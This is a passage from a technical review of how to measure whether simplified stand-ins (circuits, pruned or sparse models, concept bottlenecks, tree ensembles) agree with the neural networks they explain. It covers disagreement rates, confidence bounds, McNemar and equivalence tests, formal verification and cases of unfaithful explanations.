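Newer studies still use such averages. *The Validation Gap* (2025), which studies arithmetic in language models, keeps adding connections to a circuit until the average percentage recovered is between 99 and 101. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one average by another. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each of 16 prompts and reports an average score of 1.01, where 1 is perfect. A score can exceed 1 because some neurons outside the circuit lower the probability of the correct token. Few low scores went into this average, since 14 of the 16 circuits scored at least 0.95.

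*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses KL divergence averaged over prompts. A circuit passes if this average is at most a fifth of its value with no components retained. Errors can't cancel in this score, but it can still be low when the circuit does poorly on a few prompts out of many.

### Worst cases

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the bad prompts by calculating the KL divergence from the full model to the circuit on a million pairs of inputs. They tested the indirect-object circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function.

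Each pair consisted of a normal input and a corrupted one, such as a sentence with three different names. The circuit's parts processed the normal input, and everything outside the circuit behaved as it would on the corrupted one. The main test paired each of 1,000 normal inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs, so the two sentences in a pair could mention different places and objects. A milder test matched these details, as the circuits' discoverers had done.

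| Circuit | Mixed pairs, mean KL | Mixed pairs, 99th percentile | Mixed pairs, maximum | Matched pairs, mean KL | Matched pairs, 99th percentile | Matched pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model were certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of 55 percent. The probability would be 8 percent at 2.49 and about 0.01 percent at 8.83.

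The matched pairs are the fairer test of the original claims, because the mixed pairs also bring in information about unrelated places and objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs by arguing that the explanation of the indirect-object circuit does not depend on places or objects. Even on matched pairs, the circuit sometimes fails on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model ranks "Stephen" first, while the circuit strongly favours "Jacob".

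Many of the worst sentences in the mixed test involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, although the ten worst also include sentences about basketballs.

The greater-than circuit did much better, and its results show that KL divergence and the disagreement rate can rank cases differently. In the worst mixed pair, the divergence was 5.31, yet the model and the circuit both chose 95 as their first answer. In the worst matched pair, the divergence was only 0.60, but the model chose 30 and the circuit chose 21. Both answers were acceptable because the sentence required a year after 1520.

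### When the circuit does better than the model

If the circuit works by finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this on the full model by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again. The model then favoured the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent before.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the circuit and the model on 200 prompts of each type. The prompts in the second row of the table have an added phrase that mentions Mary once more, and those in the third row mention her three times in total.

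| Prompts | Model's average logit difference | Circuit's average logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the third kind of prompt, the model's score fell by almost two thirds, but the circuit's hardly changed. The circuit is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles those prompts, even though it would look excellent on all three kinds if judged only by its performance on the task.

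Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the test procedure. Under mean ablation, the heads that detect repeated names receive information about only one name, the second "John", so the circuit can suppress only "John", which is always the wrong answer in these prompts. In the full model, the same heads also receive information about the second "Mary", and at least one important head divides its attention between the two names.

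However, when the researchers searched for new circuits for the altered prompts, they found ones that used all the same heads, with some added connections. The original circuit is therefore not simply an artefact.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits easier to find by forcing most of the weights to be zero while training small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

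They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model, searching for the smallest set of parts that could reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the correct continuation. They fixed every other part at its average value over the training data. At this loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with comparable overall performance.

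The target loss depends on the correct continuations, not on the full model's predictions, so pruning does not reward a circuit for repeating the model's mistakes. If the full model's loss on a task is also 0.15, the circuit and the model could still choose different continuations on up to 43 percent of inputs. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to reduce its loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

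They have better evidence than the loss. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. This circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the average. The full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unlike the 0.15 target, this prediction tests the model's actual behaviour on new inputs.

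A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that pruning can produce circuits that behave unlike the full model. One experiment used a nonsense task, which was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" where the sentence called for "he" or "she". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

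Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the gender of the first name. The two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On sentences where both names had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these same-gender sentences. So circuits with almost the same loss on the pruning data made opposite predictions on new data.

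The replication mostly set the removed parts to zero instead of to their average values, and its author accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. A commenter on the post suggests that pruning can remove several important parts whose effects cancel, leaving a small circuit that gives the right output for the wrong reason.

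Sparse training does not guarantee a single circuit for each task either. Wu and colleagues found that the published sparse models still used different circuits for differently worded versions of a task.

#### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace them. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, together with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one model into that of the other at each layer. The training has three aims besides predicting text well:

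- The bridges should translate each model's activity accurately into the other's.
- If the dense model processes the text up to some layer and the sparse model takes over, the output should have a low KL divergence from the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model goes first and the dense model takes over.

The second and third aims compare the combined model's predictions with the dense model's on each input, so gains and losses can't cancel out as they can in the pruning target. But training for low divergence doesn't guarantee it, as the knowledge distillation experiments showed. The training also covers only combinations that switch between the models once.

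The researchers tested the bridges by changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In one test, they used a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed a feature that represents quotation mark type. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other test, they made a line containing "return True" look like one containing "while True", and the dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

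These experiments, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that the two sparse features correspond to something that influences the dense model's output. They do not show that the dense model calculates those features the same way the sparse model does, or that it makes the same predictions as the pruned circuit. On individual tokens, the losses of sparse and dense models were strongly correlated, but only about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts.

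A pruned circuit is a stand-in for the sparse model, which is itself a stand-in for the dense model, so disagreements can add up. If the circuit disagreed with the sparse model on 5 percent of inputs and the sparse model disagreed with the dense model on a different 5 percent, the circuit and the dense model could disagree on 10 percent.

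## How can agreement be measured directly?

Agreement can be measured by running both models on the same inputs. The fraction of inputs they label differently estimates the disagreement rate, D. This calculation doesn't require true labels, so a benefits office with 10,000 old claims that experts have checked and a million that nobody has checked could use all of them.

### Running the comparison

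The inputs should be a random sample of the cases the stand-in is supposed to explain. They should not include the stand-in's training inputs, because it usually copies the original better on those.

Both models must receive exactly the same inputs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used public records to compare compressed language models with their originals question by question, and found that some pairs on a leaderboard had no questions in common. The rule for turning a model's text into a label must also be the same for both. When Singh changed only the rule for picking out the final answer, one model's measured accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

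*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measures a language model's agreement with itself by running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 test questions. Between the two runs, 1.3 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With different software or hardware, 2.4 to 2.8 percent did. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can slightly change a total and, when two answers are nearly tied, change which one the model picks.

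It therefore makes sense to first run the original twice on the same inputs and compare the results. If it disagrees with itself on 2.5 percent of inputs, a stand-in that disagrees with it on 3 percent is about as close a copy as anyone could expect. *Sirius-Tiamat* measures this background level of disagreement for a model called Laya.

### How precise is the estimate?

If two models disagree on a share D of n sampled inputs, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is

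D ± 1.96 × √( D(1 − D) / n )

If two classifiers disagree on 80 of 1,000 inputs, the 95 percent confidence interval for their disagreement rate runs from 6.3 to 9.7 percent. For 8,000 disagreements in 100,000 inputs, it runs from 7.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many inputs, which are much easier to collect when they don't need labels.

This formula is useless if the models never disagree in the sample, because the interval then has no width. But the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − D)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the value of D at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

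D = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no reported complications. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

If two models never disagree on 3,000 random inputs, D is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The exact minimum for a 0.1 percent limit is 2,995 inputs with no disagreements. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates the same minimum for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. A single disagreement in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 percent.

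The researcher has to choose n in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the first disagreement and then reports only the run of agreements before it will get a limit that is too low. The inputs must also be independent. If 3,000 emails are 30 newsletters sent to 100 employees each, they are closer to 30 independent inputs, and the limit is nearer 10 percent than 0.1 percent.

Even if a 0.1 percent limit on the disagreement rate is valid, the stand-in and the original could still differ on up to 1,000 claims in an office that decides a million.

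### McNemar's test

Researchers who compare two models input by input often use McNemar's test, published in 1947. It tests whether the models are equally accurate, and it uses only the flips. If b is the number of inputs that only the first model gets right and c is the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to favour either one, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the models are equally accurate. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

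Here are three pairs of models, each tested on 1,000 inputs with two possible labels:

| Only first right | Only second right | Accuracy gap | Statistic | p-value | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0 | 1.2 points | 12 | 0.0005 | 1.2% |

The models in the first pair disagree twenty times as often as those in the second, but both pairs have an accuracy gap of zero and a p-value of 1. Only the third pair has a significant result, although its models agree much more often than the first pair's. So a non-significant result is no evidence that two models agree. It may not even be good evidence that they are equally accurate, because the test can miss a real difference when there are few flips.

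Singh found many real pairs like the first one. Of 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, 145 showed exactly equal accuracy, and 128 of those still had flips. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The p-value was 1, even though more than a third of the answers had flipped. With so few questions, equal counts can easily arise by chance.

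#### The standard error of an accuracy gap

Flips also determine how precisely a test can measure the gap between two accuracies. Each input adds +1 to the gap if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. If f is the share of flips and g is the gap, the standard error is

√( (f − g²) / n )

The standard error is close to √(f/n) when the gap is small, so four times as many flips double it. Kübler and colleagues' results for versions of the Llama model follow this pattern. Accuracy changes and standard errors are in percentage points.

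| Version | Change in accuracy | Standard error | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | +0.02 | 0.07 | 1.31% |
| 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 0.13 | 4.45% |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | +0.04 | 0.19 | 8.71% |
| Original weights, 8-bit attention | −0.79 | 0.19 | 9.03% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 0.22 | 12.63% |

The FP8 version and the one with 8-bit attention have almost the same share of flips, but only the second is significantly less accurate than the original. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should judge compression by testing accuracy rather than counting flips, since even an unchanged model produces some. That is sound advice for checking whether compression made a model worse, but it doesn't help someone who wants to study one version to explain another, because both versions differ from the original on roughly 9 percent or more of the questions.

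#### Testing for equivalence

A better way to support a claim of equal accuracy is an equivalence test, which Singh recommends. The researcher first declares a margin, m, such as 2 percentage points. The models pass only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the accuracy gap lies within that margin. Singh puts the number of questions needed at about

n = 6.18 × f / m²

This many questions gives about a 60 percent chance of passing if the true accuracies are equal, not the 80 percent Singh states, because the measured gap can stray too far in either direction. An 80 percent chance takes nearly 40 percent more questions, for a total of 8.56 × f / m².

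Singh's formula requires 1,855 questions for a 2-point equivalence margin at the median flip rate of 12 percent, and four times as many for a 1-point margin. Harder tests don't necessarily need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs 749 questions to MMLU's 2,164, because compression typically flips fewer answers on GPQA. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and found none with a margin declared in advance.

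This is still a test of accuracy. With about 1,700 questions and a 2-point margin, a pair with equal true accuracies and 40 flips each way per 1,000 inputs would have an 80 percent chance of passing it. To test agreement similarly, a researcher can set the highest acceptable D in advance and check that the upper limit of D's confidence interval falls below that value. Singh also wants developers to publish their models' answers to every question, which would let any reader calculate D. None of the 16 sources published these answers for the tasks behind their claims.

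### Agreement on different kinds of input

An overall agreement rate can be high simply because both models are accurate. If each is 99 percent accurate, they must agree on at least 98 percent of inputs. One remedy is to compare the stand-in's agreement rate with that of an unrelated model of similar accuracy, as Stanton and colleagues did with a student trained from a different teacher. Another is to report agreement separately for the inputs that matter most.

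#### The original's errors

In the benefits-office audit, the rules and the network agreed on 92 percent of claims but on only 33 percent of those the network got wrong. The second figure is the relevant one if the rules are meant to explain the network's mistakes. With more than two labels, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree, so a mistake should count as agreement only if both give the same wrong label.

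This measurement needs true labels, and an accurate original makes few errors to test on. The table shows how many errors to expect from a model with 99 percent accuracy. The last column assumes that the stand-in repeats all of them in the test. It gives an upper bound, calculated with the exact version of the rule of three, on the share of errors the stand-in would fail to repeat in general.

| Labelled inputs | Original's errors | Upper limit on errors not repeated |
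|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 29,900 | 299 | 1% |

A test with 1,000 labelled inputs can show near-perfect agreement overall without showing whether the stand-in fails to repeat a quarter of the original classifier's mistakes. If the original made 10 mistakes and the stand-in repeated 8 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share it repeats would run from 44 to 97 percent.

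#### Subgroups and low-confidence inputs

Dividing inputs by subgroup or by the original classifier's confidence doesn't require true labels, so these samples can be large. Each subgroup needs its own sample. If only 20 of 3,000 claims came from students, finding no disagreements among the 3,000 is weak evidence that the classifiers agree on students' claims. With 20 subgroups, about one of the 95 percent intervals will miss the true value by chance, so a single surprising result should be checked with a second sample.

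Disagreements tend to cluster where the original has little confidence in its answer. Suppose that a tenth of inputs are low-confidence and the models disagree on 30 percent of them, but on only 1 percent of the others. The overall disagreement rate is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%

An agreement rate of 96.1 percent would hide frequent disagreement on the close calls.

Kübler and colleagues looked for such inputs in a test of 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness in its choice of words, and found 5,604 questions that it either always or never answered correctly. When they left these stable questions out of a comparison with the 4-bit version, the remaining questions still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips.

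They recommend removing stable questions to shorten accuracy tests. To measure agreement, a researcher can likewise sample extra low-confidence inputs, but must then weight each group by its real share of all inputs, as in the calculation above. Otherwise the estimate of overall disagreement will be too high.

### How uncertain is error consistency?

Error consistency (κ) corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but it is noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for it with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws N inputs at random from a test of N inputs, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the κ values form the interval.

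When two models have the same accuracy, κ can be interpreted as the share of inputs on which one copies the other. Suppose both have accuracy a, and the second copies the first on a share p of inputs and makes independent errors on the rest. Exactly one model can be correct only on the inputs that aren't copied, so this happens on (1 − p) × 2a(1 − a) of all inputs. Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = p. A κ of 0.6 is therefore what you would expect if one model copied the other on 60 percent of inputs. When the accuracies differ, κ also depends on the size of the difference.

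In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the confidence interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. In a study of 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues had found a difference of roughly that size between the κ of two people and the κ of a person and a network. Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study and confirmed that people are more consistent with one another than with the networks. But the intervals of networks next to each other in the ranking overlapped, so the exact order was uncertain. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten apart from the leader could have been second.

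Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 inputs, with accuracy around 75 percent and no higher than 90 percent. Very accurate models make too few errors to compare. κ is zero if only one model is perfect, however accurate the other is, and undefined if both are perfect.

A researcher can't choose the original model's accuracy but can choose harder inputs, and the result then applies to those inputs. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) also object that κ depends too much on accuracy. They instead correlate how strongly the two models' internal activity favours one category over another.

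### Proof instead of sampling

The models may disagree on inputs outside the sample, however large it is. A proof can show that they agree on every input in a specified set, which for some small models can include every possible input.

#### Exact agreement between trees

Decision trees are well suited to proofs of agreement because a tree ensemble, which combines the scores of many trees, divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and gives the same answer throughout each one. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) describes two methods that use this property. One of the two, born-again tree ensembles, converts a whole ensemble into a single tree that gives the same answer to every input. That tree can stand in for the ensemble with a disagreement rate of exactly zero, though it must also be small enough to read.

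The other method, FIPE, comes from *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024). It keeps as few of the original trees as possible and changes their weights. FIPE first finds the smallest ensemble that matches the original on a list of inputs. It then searches all possible inputs for one on which the two ensembles disagree, and adds any it finds to the list. It repeats these steps until the search proves that no such input exists.

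Finding the smallest ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The method still worked efficiently for large ensembles on real datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that programs that solve one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but scale is still a challenge.

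A requirement to agree on every possible input also covers inputs that never occur, such as a two-year-old with 40 years of work experience. Yajima and Matsui's method, PINE, requires agreement only on plausible inputs. It scores how unusual each input is and uses a sample to set a cut-off, so that a new input drawn the same way as the sample scores below the cut-off with probability at least 1 − α. The pruned ensemble provably gives every input below the cut-off the same label as the original ensemble does, so the chance of disagreement on a new input is at most α.

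In a small example with 30 trees, FIPE had to keep 11, while PINE kept only 4. A user can also check whether a particular input is below the cut-off. If it is, the two models are certain to agree on it. An overall agreement rate cannot establish this for an individual input.

#### Neural networks

Agreement is harder to prove for neural networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) notes that earlier methods guaranteed the same label from two networks only for small parts of the input space. Its own method is designed to prove that the second network gives the same label as the first on all inputs where the first network's confidence is above a chosen level. This leaves out the low-confidence inputs, where disagreement is most likely, so researchers would still need to sample those.

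A proof may also apply to an idealised network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which calculates with exact real numbers, from the deployed network, which rounds them. If two labels are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the network predicts, even though the proof is correct.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this kind of proof to parts of language models. They compare either a multi-layer perceptron with the readable network that replaces it, or the numbers passing through a layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. For a given set of inputs to the layer, they look for a bound δ on how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's. They call a replacement "faithful" if δ is small enough, but δ measures how closely the outputs match, not whether the two networks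 calculate them in the same way.

To build the set, they reword a sentence in many ways and record the numbers that reach the layer. The set is the smallest box that contains all these points, so it also includes combinations that no actual sentence produced. A verification program calculates a range that must contain every possible difference within the box. The range may be too wide, so it gives an upper bound on the largest difference. A separate search for inputs with large differences gives a lower bound.

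The table shows the median bounds for a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Rewording of the sentence | Largest difference found | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Whole sentence rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 |

The true maximum lies between the two columns, and the uncertainty grows with the size of the box. In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Both the lower and upper bounds rose, so the verification program's conservative estimates can't explain the increase.

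These bounds do not yet show that two whole models choose the same next token. A proof that no logit changes by more than ε would guarantee the same first choice wherever that choice leads by more than 2ε. Ladner and Althoff propose to build such a proof by verifying one block at a time and checking that every possible output of a block falls inside the box of inputs already verified for the next. Their boxes are still too small for this, and the one in layer 6 of GPT-2 would have to be about five times larger.

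## What remains unproven when the outputs do agree?

Two models that agree on every input in a test may still disagree on other inputs, rely on different parts of the input, or compute their answers differently. Suppose the rules and the network in the benefits office made the same decision on all 10,000 old claims. The rules might refuse people with large savings while the network refuses people over 60, and their decisions would still match if the people over 60 in those claims were also the ones with large savings. The two would then make different decisions about a 30-year-old with large savings.

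### Agreement on other inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets. In a string such as ([]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The training set had 200,000 strings, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after the brackets they close.

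Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of the model that selects which earlier bracket to use by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. They reduced these lists to the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training strings, a common way to make a model's internal activity easier to plot and interpret.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still right almost every time, but the simplified model's predictions often differed. Anyone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar patterns.

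Another simplification had the opposite fault. It made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of several. This version agreed closely with the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but less closely on more deeply nested strings, so agreement on one kind of unfamiliar input does not guarantee agreement on another. The original was right about 75 percent of the time on the deeper strings, and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still failed, apparently because it also attended to others.

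A simplified, eight-dimensional version of the model repeated some of the original's mistakes. At moderate depths, both models tended to look at a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond ten levels, their mistakes differed, so the simplified model could help explain the original's errors only at depths like those in training.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting. The gap was largest for a head that helps the model copy words from earlier in the function. Simplifying that head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and as little as 61 percent in the other languages. As in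 the *Circuit Tracing* test, these figures cover only predictions that the original got right.

The simplified models may have failed because the researchers chose the dimensions using only training data. Adding unfamiliar inputs might help, but some features that matter for them may vary too little to be among the main dimensions. All of these models were small. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

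### Dependence on the same parts of the input

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded each model's log-odds for "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which they call the sentence's attribution. If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 3 to 1, its attribution is 2. Two models could both start at 3 but depend on different sentences in the passage.

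For each pair of models, Chlenski and colleagues calculated r², the squared correlation, between the two models' log-odds and between their attributions. An r² of 1 means one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table shows the median over all pairs.

| Questions included | Predictions, median r² | Attributions, median r² |
|---|---|---|
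| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| True answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| True answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| True answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| True answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Much of the 0.72 correlation between models' predictions in the first row comes from accuracy. Any two competent models favour "yes" when the true answer is yes and "no" when it is no, so their predictions correlate strongly even if the models share nothing else. Attributions are less affected, because subtracting one log-odds from the other cancels a model's general lean towards the right answer. This makes models appear to agree much more on answers than on reasons. Holding the true answer fixed removes the effect of accuracy, and the gap between predictions and attributions nearly disappears.

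In the last two rows, the attributions correlate more strongly than the predictions. But keeping only questions that both models get right also narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation, so this doesn't show that the models agree more on reasons than on answers. These rows are still the most relevant to whether one model can stand in for the other. The models give the same label to every question in them, yet one model's attributions account for only about half of the variation in the other's.

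Measurement noise explains little of the shortfall. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements, r² was at least 0.91, and when they shuffled the attributions, it was 0.175. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced the median for attributions to 0.17, while the median for predictions stayed at 0.72.

A stand-in model can be much more reliable on some prompts than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o, a closed one. On the third of prompts where one segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for chance and 63 percent for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. Its confidence in its own answer did not help to identify the prompts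 on which it was reliable.

Comparing the models' internal activity could not replace this test. The open models distributed their attention over the text in much the same way (median r² of 0.90), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another's attributions (r² of 0.002). Attributions also have limits. Deleting a sentence can leave an unnatural passage, and the result shows what a model's answer depends on but not how the model uses it.

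### The same internal computation

Two sorting programs can put every possible list in the same order while using different algorithms. So even a proof that two models agree on all inputs would not show that they work the same way. Oh and Jin (2026) similarly argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a scientific model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly need not share its structure.

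The difference between two sorting programs matters to someone who wants to modify the original, because a change that works in one program may do nothing in the other. Someone who only wants to predict outputs could ignore the difference. For neural networks, it also matters for prediction, because tests cover few of the possible inputs and different computations may give different outputs on the rest.

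#### Random concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model can match its original perfectly even if its concepts are meaningless. Such a model might name a bird's species from scores for "yellow belly" and "black crown". Schmalwasser and colleagues built models whose concepts were random mixtures of the original network's activations, the numbers it computes just before its final classification. On CIFAR-100, accuracy approached the original's as the number of random concepts increased. Models with concepts from standard sources did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

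Random mixtures work because they can preserve all the information in the activations. Suppose the activations for an image are x = 3 and y = 1, and two random concepts give scores of 2x + y = 7 and x − y = 2. Solving these equations recovers x and y. A classifier can do the equivalent and then apply the original's rule, even if someone has labelled the two scores "yellow belly" and "black crown".

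Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a classifier can recover every prediction exactly under three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a linear subspace of m dimensions, so m numbers are enough to describe them.
- The original's final step is linear, meaning that it scores each label by a weighted sum of the activations.
- There are at least m random concepts, and any function applied to their scores is reversible.

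In symbols, the activations are a = Uz, where z contains the m numbers, and the concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix and σ is the reversible function. The classifier recovers the activations as

a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

where (PU)⁺, the pseudoinverse, undoes multiplication by PU. It then applies the original's weights to a, so the disagreement rate is exactly zero.

This proof shows that such a classifier is possible, not that training will find it, and real activations may fit the first assumption only roughly. The proof's stand-in even performs the original's final calculation, but the explanation would mislead a reader into thinking that the bird's belly and crown had determined the answer.

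Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects, such as a red striped square, to test whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. They compared each model's trained classifier with a fixed rule that assigns the label directly from the concept names, so that high scores for "red", "striped" and "square" always give the label "red striped square".

| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy of trained classifier | Accuracy of fixed rule |
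|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% |
| Concept labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Correct concept labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing among the 36 labels would be right about 3 percent of the time. The trained classifiers had learned to compensate for bad concept scores, so the problem did not show in their accuracy. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but the detector's errors were systematic.

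#### Exact matches by construction

The full replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* matched the original on only half of its test prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for each prompt they study. The local model adds a fixed correction for the substitute layers' errors on that prompt. It also keeps the attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model gets information, at their values from the original model. With these two changes, its outputs match the original's exactly.

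This agreement is not evidence that the features are right, because a worse set of features would also match the outputs, with larger corrections. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the mechanisms may differ. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of how a different mechanism can arise. It involves a transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. The substitute layers in *Circuit Tracing* are also transcoders. Olah's original calculates the absolute value of each number in a list:

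|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution, with separate features for the positive and negative values of each number.

Olah then made one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. It had memorised the list, which the original model never did. Training favours this shortcut because it penalises active features, and one feature can replace three. Memorisation increased when the list appeared more often and when the penalty was stronger.

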